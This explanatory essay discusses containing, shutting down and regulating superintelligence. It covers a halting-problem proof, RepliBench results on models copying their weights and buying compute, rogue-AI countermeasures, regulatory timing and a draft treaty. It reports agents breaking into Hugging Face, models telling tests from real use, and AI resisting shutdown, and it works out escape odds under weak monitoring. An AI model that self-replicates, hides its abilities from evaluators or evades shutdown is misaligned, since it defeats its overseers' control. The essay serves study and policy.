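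People can weaken safeguards even when they have no profit motive. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, claimed that for years the codes for unlocking Minuteman missiles were all zeros, to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denied it.

A law requiring human approval could reduce the commercial pressure to drop it, because companies that kept it would no longer lose business to domestic rivals that didn't. The law would do less about foreign competition, and inspectors would have to check that approvers actually read the requests.

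### What the halting problem proves

Restrictions would matter less if developers could tell in advance whether a program would do harm. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove that no procedure can do this for every program.

The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, you could write a program that applies the checker to its own code and then does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program whichever result it gave.

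Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm as follows:

1. Suppose a checker called Harm exists. For any program and input, it correctly reports in a finite time whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation. If T stops, HaltHarm then does something that certainly harms people.
3. HaltHarm is therefore harmful if T stops, and harmless if T runs forever.
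4. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm would therefore also reveal whether T stops.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

For example, T might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Nobody has found one. To judge HaltHarm, the checker would have to determine whether such a number exists and settle every other question of this kind.

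The proof is valid, but it rules out only a checker that works on every program. Anyone can show that a program which prints the date and stops is harmless, and engineers have formally verified restricted kinds of software, such as programs that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that these techniques won't work on a superintelligence, which would be able to run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Engineers could also verify the barrier instead of the system behind it, because a lock that opens only when somebody turns a key is simple enough to check, however complicated the system is.

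The conclusion also depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that blocks everything fails this test, even though it would prevent all the harm. A strategy that allows only actions shown to be safe also fails, because it would block some harmless ones. This second strategy would make the system less useful, but no theorem rules it out.

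The proof even assumes that isolation works, since it treats T as harmless because T runs cut off from the world. It also assumes that the superintelligent machine can take at least one action that harms people. Restricting access means removing such actions. Removing all of them may be impossible if the system talks to people, but the obstacle would be that people can be persuaded, not a limit on computation.

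Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle their halting problem is solvable. A machine with a finite number of possible states, and no new input, must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. This helps little in practice, because 300 bits of memory can be in about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The theorem applies equally to an ordinary phone. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They leave open whether anyone could have similar confidence in a superintelligence. They do establish that no tool, including another AI system, can correctly classify every possible AI system as harmless or dangerous.

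### Could an escaped system copy itself?

A developer can usually stop a system that runs only on the developer's own machines. To survive a shutdown, the system would need copies elsewhere. Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks, to measure the abilities this would take. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's files off the developer's machines, setting up a copy on new computers and keeping it running there. None of the five leading models they tested posed a credible threat, though the models succeeded at many of the individual tasks.

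The UK AI Security Institute later reported results for 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as buying computing power from a cloud company, and struggled to set up copies and keep them running. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection. It had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being told to.

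A model that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks would complete an escape requiring four such steps in a row only about 13% of the time. But twenty independent attempts would give it a 94% chance of escaping at least once, provided that nobody noticed the failures and intervened. Good monitoring may therefore matter more than a model's chance of success on any one attempt. The test results stop about a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so they probably understate what the best models can do now.

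### Switching it off

Even the developer may struggle to stop a large system quickly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a company can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many of them and have no single off switch. OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

An automatic brake would not depend on staff judgement. In June 2026, staff at OpenAI let a hacking test continue after an alarm. But each false alarm would interrupt legitimate work, so the company using the brake would be tempted to make it less sensitive. Software that can shut down a data centre also has extensive access, so an attacker would want to control it.

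According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), once somebody has trained a dangerous system, restrictions on training matter less and governments need to focus on stopping people from running it. Stopping them becomes very hard if copies are running in many countries.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025), Vermeer looked at last resorts against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He cites 2024 work by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR for the scenario in which an AI copies itself across the internet and coordinates the copies. He considered three measures that might have global reach and that the United States could conceivably take alone at short notice.

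| Measure | Why it might fail | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space | Buildings shield equipment, and nobody can know the full effect without trying it | Power grids could fail, and other nuclear powers might retaliate |
| Shutting down the internet | It has no central switch, and traffic can take other routes | Finance, utilities, emergency services and armed forces depend on it |
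| Releasing AI tools that compete with the rogue system for computing power or delete it | The tools are speculative and might lose to a sophisticated opponent | People might lose control of the tools as well |

Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective. For example, he estimated that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong enough electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 nuclear detonations, which other countries could easily mistake for the start of a war. He recommended coordinating and planning before a crisis, and above all preventing one.

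Vermeer's assessment is preliminary, and it leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a group of data centres. He thinks these would probably be better options if people knew where the AI was running. They could be enough against a system that needs thousands of specialised chips, because those chips are mostly in large data centres that are hard to hide. They would be much less effective against a system that could run on ordinary office computers, and nobody knows which kind a superintelligence would be.

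People would also have to realise what they were dealing with. In the RAND exercise on rogue agents, the players learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI systems were behind the cyberattack. The designers chose that delay, so it isn't a finding of the exercise, but it is close to the nine days OpenAI took to learn that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### The cost of disconnecting everyone

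The internet is hard to shut down because its designers built it to keep working when parts fail. Vermeer counts more than 600 active or planned submarine cables and more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, in addition to satellites and private links. He thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect all of this in time.

A government can disconnect one country, however. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off almost all internet access for about five days during mass protests. The OECD put the direct cost at about $90 million, not counting losses to businesses such as tourism and call centres. The protesters carried on without the internet, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

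A worldwide shutdown now would do far more damage, because industrial control systems, payments, traffic control and public safety all rely on the internet. The world produces roughly $330 billion of goods and services a day, so stopping even a tenth of that would cost about $33 billion a day. Some people would also die, for instance because an ambulance went to the wrong address.

The shutdown would also take away the tools people need to fight the AI. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. If they missed one copy, that copy could start spreading again when the network came back.

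Some partial shutdowns might harm people more than they hinder the AI. The domain name system translates memorable names into the numerical addresses that computers use. If it stopped working, most people couldn't find their bank's website, but a capable AI could use the addresses directly.

The harm a shutdown would cause makes it hard for officials to act early. Suppose they think a warning has a 10% chance of being right, and that a shutdown would stop a real threat one time in five. They would be causing certain harm for a 2% chance of preventing a disaster. If the disaster is human extinction, 2% may be reason enough, but officials would probably want better evidence first, and the AI could keep spreading while they waited.

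Preparation would make a shutdown less harmful. Hospitals and banks can practise working offline, and governments can agree in advance who may order a shutdown and how to tell one another that it isn't an attack. Vermeer thinks a quick physical disconnection would require significant changes to the internet's infrastructure. But a government that could disconnect its citizens quickly to stop an AI could also do it to stop a protest, as Egypt's government did.

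## Why make rules before such systems exist?

Because people might be unable to stop a hostile superintelligence once it had spread around the world, many of those who worry about one want rules in place before anybody builds it. Their argument has four premises:

1. The harm may be irreversible, so people can't wait to learn from it.
2. Governments take years to make rules and enforce them.
3. AI systems may improve a great deal in those years.
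4. Rivals will agree to limits more readily before one of them has a decisive lead.

Governments could probably wait if the harm were repairable, laws took only a week to pass, or AI improved slowly. The point about rivals is a separate reason to start early, and applies even if progress is slow. None of these premises determines which rules to make.

### Learning from accidents

People usually regulate a technology after it has hurt somebody. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article about forty years of experience, gives the example of cars, which countries started to clean up only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. The rules did catch up, but the article counts this pattern as a success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

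Aviation and nuclear power did better, even though nobody could calculate the chance of a rare disaster precisely. Engineers built in several layers of protection, and competent organisations ran the equipment and learned from minor failures how to prevent major ones. Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal power killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

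Frontier AI is like nuclear power in one helpful way, because only a few companies train the best models and they do it in large data centres. But the article also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the risks that societies manage badly, and that describes AI well. Engineers could study the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island because the damage stayed in one place. If a superintelligent system took permanent control, nobody would be able to apply what they had learned from the failure.

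Smaller accidents may come first, as the break-in at Hugging Face did, and governments can learn from them. The risk of an irreversible disaster is therefore a stronger reason for early rules if AI might go from minor accidents to a major one with little in between.

### Too early and too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described a general form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

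The Collingridge dilemma, which people often cite in favour of early regulation, equally implies that early regulators won't understand the technology well enough to regulate it well. Collingridge's advice was to make mistakes easier to correct. The methods that Genus and Stirling list include keeping several technical options open and making technology more tolerant of error. This advice is harder to follow with a superintelligence than with a power station, because a superintelligence might try to stop people from shutting it down.

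The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments launched after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, describes an "evidence dilemma" in governing AI. According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Governments that wait for more evidence may not get it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The 2025 edition of their report describes two ways governments can act without full evidence. They can agree on safeguards that take effect when new evidence of danger appears, or require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

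### How long governments take

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the years that Congress can take to act. He accepts that governments are often slow for good reasons, since they have grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily.

| Rule or institution | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time taken |
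|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: European Commission's enforcement powers | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act: first duties for high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | July 1957 | Almost 12 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | March 1970 | 24 years 7 months |
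| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | January 1989 | 3 years 7 months |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act | Bill introduced, 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 6 days |

The date for the Commission's powers comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the think tank BISI on the review of the same name. Parts of the Act took effect earlier, including its bans on certain uses in February 2025. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

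The nuclear intervals look longer partly because they are measured from a bomb rather than a proposal. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and it was founded less than four years later. But by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

Governments can act quickly when a danger is obvious and someone has prepared. Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week partly because officials had already drafted a bill for a flu pandemic. An AI emergency might create the same urgency, but the new powers would help only if people still had enough time and control to use them. Drafting emergency laws in advance is also much less burdensome than imposing full regulation now.

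### How much AI changes in the meantime

METR's measurements of task length give a rough idea of how far AI might advance while legislators work on rules. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates the doubling time for the length of tasks that leading models complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate depends heavily on the starting year. Two later estimates, by AISI and Anthropic, are both close to four months.

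| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in task length over two years |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times |
| AISI and Anthropic | About 4 months | 64 times |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 296 times |

If the length of the tasks AI systems can handle doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. If a law took two years and systems could handle 16-hour tasks when work on it began, they could handle 1,024-hour tasks, or about six months of full-time work, by the time it was finished. The EU took more than five years to get from proposal to enforcement.

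There are good reasons not to extend these trends very far. METR itself doubts its measurements above 16 hours, and a correction it made in March 2026 cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The task lengths are also based on a model succeeding half the time, which is a low standard. METR's January table gave Claude Opus 4.5 a task length of 320 minutes, but Bengio and colleagues wrote a month later that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear score, and a system that can do longer ones may not be able to persuade an engineer or run a secret factory.

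The resources needed for growth could also run out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year and could grow by another factor of roughly 10,000 before it meets limits such as electricity supply. At the same pace, it would reach those limits in about six years.

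Progress might instead speed up. Forethought's paper estimates that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability is growing about 25-fold a year, because each year running a system takes about a tenth as much computing power and the available hardware grows 2.5-fold. If those systems could do research as well as people, total research effort would grow very fast. Bengio and colleagues think progress by 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

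Supporters of early rules cite rapid progress as a reason to act, but it also makes the rules go out of date sooner. If systems change 64-fold while a law is being prepared, its technical details may be obsolete when it takes effect. This favours laws that create an agency with power to revise the details, although such laws give officials a lot of discretion.

### Which problems can wait?

One argument for waiting is that an aligned superintelligence could presumably help people write better rules than they can write today, and that the rules may not matter if a misaligned one takes over. On this view, people should work on alignment now and leave the rest until later.

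Forethought's paper accepts that some problems can be left until later. Human researchers have less reason to search for new drugs now if AI will soon do it far faster, and controls on nanotechnology can mostly wait because the technology will probably arrive late.

Some problems will arrive before a superintelligence exists to help with them. A small group that had seized a country with moderately capable AI would be very unlikely to ask a later superintelligence to restore democracy. Some opportunities also close early. For example, governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these may affect how many drones countries build later. Negotiating treaties, training officials and replacing leaders also take time, and a superintelligence might not speed them up much.

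*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought they would have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within even 24 hours.

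### Agreement before anyone is ahead

Forethought's paper argues that rivals should find it easiest to share power while none of them knows who will win. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it.

Suppose two rivals each value a share of the total by its square root, so that each increase adds less value than the last. A guaranteed half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to each rival. An even chance of getting everything or nothing is worth only 0.5, so both have a selfish reason to agree to share. Once one rival knows it will win, it can have everything, which is worth 1, so it no longer has a selfish reason to share.

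Overconfidence can prevent a deal much earlier. If each rival values a share of the total at its square root and thinks it has an 80% chance of winning everything, each will demand at least 64%, because √0.64 is 0.8. These demands add up to 128%, so no split can satisfy both rivals.

Attempts to make rules early have had mixed results. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, countries agreed not to claim territory on the Moon, two years before anybody landed there. But in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union rejected the terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later and let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. Countries can still reach an agreement late, but it may favor those that are already ahead.

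An early agreement also has to hold after one country wins the race to build superintelligence. That country might be strong enough to ignore the agreement, so the parties would need some means of enforcement that it couldn't simply remove.

### A rule for deciding when to act

A government could compare the benefit and cost of acting now with a simple rule:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability that a dangerous system arrives before a later law could take effect, and r is the share of the risk that acting now would remove beyond what a later law would. L is the expected loss if the system arrives without the rule, and C is the extra cost of acting now.

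Suppose a catastrophe would do $1,000 trillion of damage, about eight years of world output, and that a dangerous system has a 5% chance of causing it. L is then $50 trillion. With two invented sets of values for p and r, the rule gives opposite answers:

| | Acting now wins | Waiting wins |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival (p) | 20% | 2% |
| Share of risk removed (r) | 10% | 2% |
| Expected loss (L) | $50 trillion | $50 trillion |
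| Expected benefit (p × r × L) | $1 trillion | $20 billion |
| Cost of acting (C) | $300 billion | $300 billion |

Someone can therefore take the danger seriously and still prefer to wait, if they expect superintelligence to take decades and doubt that legislators know what rules to write. But they should still support cheap measures. If having companies report serious AI accidents cost $1 billion in total and removed the same 2% of the risk, acting would be better than waiting in both columns.

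A badly designed rule can increase the risk, for instance by driving development to less careful companies. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of removing 10% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 10%. On average it removes only 2%. Even with a 20% chance of early arrival, the expected benefit falls to $200 billion, which is less than the cost.

The rule stops being useful if people treat extinction as an infinite loss. It would then justify any measure with the slightest chance of preventing extinction, whatever its downsides, even if two such measures contradicted each other.

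### The case for waiting

Early rules may target the wrong technology. A law based on the seed AI in Bostrom's 2014 book would probably have been of little use for the language models that came later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models. Even a recent definition can become outdated. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, so a law based only on measurements of the initial training would miss them.

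Amodei says he preferred disclosure to stricter rules in 2023 and 2024 because he feared that a law written ahead of time would burden companies with pointless requirements while missing the main dangers. Anthropic supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, partly so that legislators would have better evidence later. Amodei now thinks that this evidence exists, that governments are at least a year behind, and that they need binding rules.

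His change of mind shows how to handle the evidence dilemma well, but it also shows the limits of waiting. Congress can take several years to act, so if it starts only when the evidence is clear, it may finish much too late. Legislators could reduce the damage from bad early rules by making them expire unless they are renewed.

Regulation can also protect large companies from competition. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Anthropic may be sincere in asking for regulation and still benefit from it. Governments can exempt small developers, at least until their systems become dangerous. Waiting doesn't solve the problem, because more businesses acquire a stake in a technology as it spreads, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how they obstruct later rules.

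Rules about superintelligence could also distract governments from people whom AI is already harming. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI in scams, blackmail and fake intimate images well documented, though they lack good data on how common these are. Some early measures, such as better security at AI companies, would help with both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. But a treaty on superintelligence would not help someone who has lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam, and the officials negotiating it would have less time to work on preventing fraud.

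All these objections are stronger if progress is slow. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread over decades, governments will have time to watch what happens and correct their mistakes.

### The cost of delay for people now alive

Bostrom did more than almost anyone to draw attention to the danger of superintelligence, but he has also made a detailed case against long delays in building it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In this argument, he considers only the interests of people already alive.

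He starts by assuming that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everybody's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

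The 97% figure is based on average lifespans, but few people would accept an almost certain early death for a 3% chance of living for centuries. Bostrom therefore adds models in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, and the best choice in these models is somewhat more cautious.

He also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Waiting saves lives as long as the fall in AI risk outweighs the deaths from other causes. In his basic model, the best delay in years is:

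t = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk from launching today, m₀ is the present yearly death rate of 1/40, and m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. If research cuts the risk by a fraction g each year, s is −ln(1 − g). When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
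|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Here "falls 10% a year" means a drop from 20% to 18%, not to 10%. Long delays make sense in this model only if the initial risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace.

Bostrom's biggest omission is future generations, which he leaves out deliberately. He notes that his own earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

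Delaying superintelligence can be worthwhile even without counting future generations. About 170,000 people die each day, so a one-year pause would lead to at most 62 million deaths that superintelligence could have prevented, equal to about 0.8% of the people now alive. If the pause reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, it would save more of these people than it lost, on average. This calculation gives an old person's death the same weight as a child's, and nobody knows how much a year's pause would reduce the risk.

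Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI is ready and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers will learn most when they can study the actual system. If a pause comes too early, he warns, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would do more good. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, ending it could bring a sudden and more dangerous jump in capabilities. A temporary pause could also become permanent, so that nobody ever gets the benefits.

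Even a short, late pause needs some preparation. A government that began drafting the law only when AGI was ready might still be drafting it when the pause should end. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause on its own and use up its lead, but he admits that this lead is now only a few months. Developers may also choose too short a pause. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

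## Should building superintelligence be banned until it is shown to be safe?

Developers who choose when to pause may pause too briefly or not at all. Many people therefore want governments to ban superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Such a ban would need a test for when to lift it, a way to detect violations, and an authority strong enough to stop them. The authority is the hardest part, because a body that can stop anyone on Earth from building superintelligence could itself be dangerous.

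### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. In about thirty words, the statement calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

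The signatories include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Most of the famous signatories have no special knowledge of AI, so the list is better evidence of support across politics than of agreement among experts.

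The institute also released a poll of Americans. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the 95% may include people who had no opinion or wanted only light rules. A later poll, cited in The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), found that Americans prefer human control to fast development by eight to one. Neither result measures support for a treaty that restricts research or permits air strikes.

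Both conditions are vague. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, and AI researchers are currently evenly split on whether they want faster or slower progress. A ban might also delay the consensus it requires, because researchers can't study a system that nobody is allowed to build. Supporters can answer that researchers can still learn a lot from existing models. Russell wrote that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*), though in practice it would be a ban until someone could meet that demand.

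Some campaigners ask for less than a ban. Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver to lawmakers, calls only for a global slowdown through international agreements.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants a treaty that bans superintelligence completely. In a June 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion, he argued that governments could enforce a ban because advanced AI depends on so few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds the machines needed to make them. The data centres are also visible from space. Miotti warned that within a few years better algorithms and chips might make superintelligence cheap enough to build unobserved.

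He also pointed out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But four countries now have nuclear weapons besides the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. That may be a respectable record for a nuclear treaty, but it would be a failure for a treaty on superintelligence if a single superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### What a treaty might contain

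The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers with commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under a director-general would run it day to day. Other countries would join for security and continued access to AI chips.

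The draft limits training compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

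These limits are low enough that the treaty would forbid training another model like V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and the treaty would allow people to keep using them.

Each country would have to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. The chips would have to be kept in declared buildings that inspectors can visit. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption, and rerun a sample of the computing work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. They might also require slow connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running one. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory.

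If somebody suspected a secret site, the council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council would decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues propose to partly make up for this by having both countries run their own verification, including spying, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

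The restrictions on research are probably the most controversial part. Countries would have to stop people from developing better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or driving cars, could continue. Scher and colleagues cite a 1946 American law that makes information about how to build nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it.

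A country accused of breaking the rules would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could use sabotage or military force against AI hardware, even in a country that had never signed. The attacking member would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was gone. It could not annex territory or overthrow a government.

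### Secret projects

The largest cluster that anyone could run without registering it has the power of 16 H100s. Each H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses as its standard, so 16 perform about 1.58 × 10^16. The time they need to reach the banned amount of compute is:

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

Chips rarely run at full speed, but they work about twice as fast at lower precision. Scher and colleagues assume chips run at half of that faster rate, which gives the same two years.

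The limit on retraining existing models is easier to break. Anyone can download a capable model, and the same 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. Someone could therefore illegally improve a powerful model without owning an illegal number of chips.

Larger hidden clusters would be much faster. The table assumes the same speed per chip and compares the treaty's limit with 10^27 FLOP, a round-number guess at the compute for a very large training run in 2026. The middle column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily governments could find each cluster.

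| H100s | Chance of discovery | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No need to register | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | Finding smaller clusters may be quite difficult | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy to find | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | Easy to find | 3 hours | 117 days |

Someone with 1,000 chips, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, could break the limit in under two weeks and might never be caught. But the resulting model would be trained with a thousandth of the compute used in a very large training run today. The low limit therefore provides a safety margin, because someone could break it and still be far from superintelligence.

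### Better algorithms

The margin shrinks as people find better ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over six years 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train a model that takes 10^27 today. If the restrictions on research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, this would take about 17 years.

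Progress can also come in jumps. The same research estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Inspectors would have no warning of a secret discovery of that size.

The restrictions might slow this down because few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, which is still few enough to keep in touch with. Most scientists also obey the law, and a researcher who can't publish or get funding will probably switch subjects. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers could secretly work on a different kind of AI.

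The draft also assumes that running existing models does little to speed up AI research. That looked reasonable in August 2025, but OpenAI has since claimed to have an automated research intern. A treaty signed now might therefore have to monitor what people use their models for, as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues warned that waiting would make such monitoring necessary, and that it would be more invasive.

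### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang doubt that rivals would keep a promise to stop building superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), they argue that a moratorium without verification would be ineffective because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain countries instead.

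Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will dominate it or lose control of the system. It can respond by corrupting the training run, attacking the data centre's computers or, in the extreme, bombing the data centre. If both countries know this, neither gains much by racing ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks. They suggest making it more stable by agreeing which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

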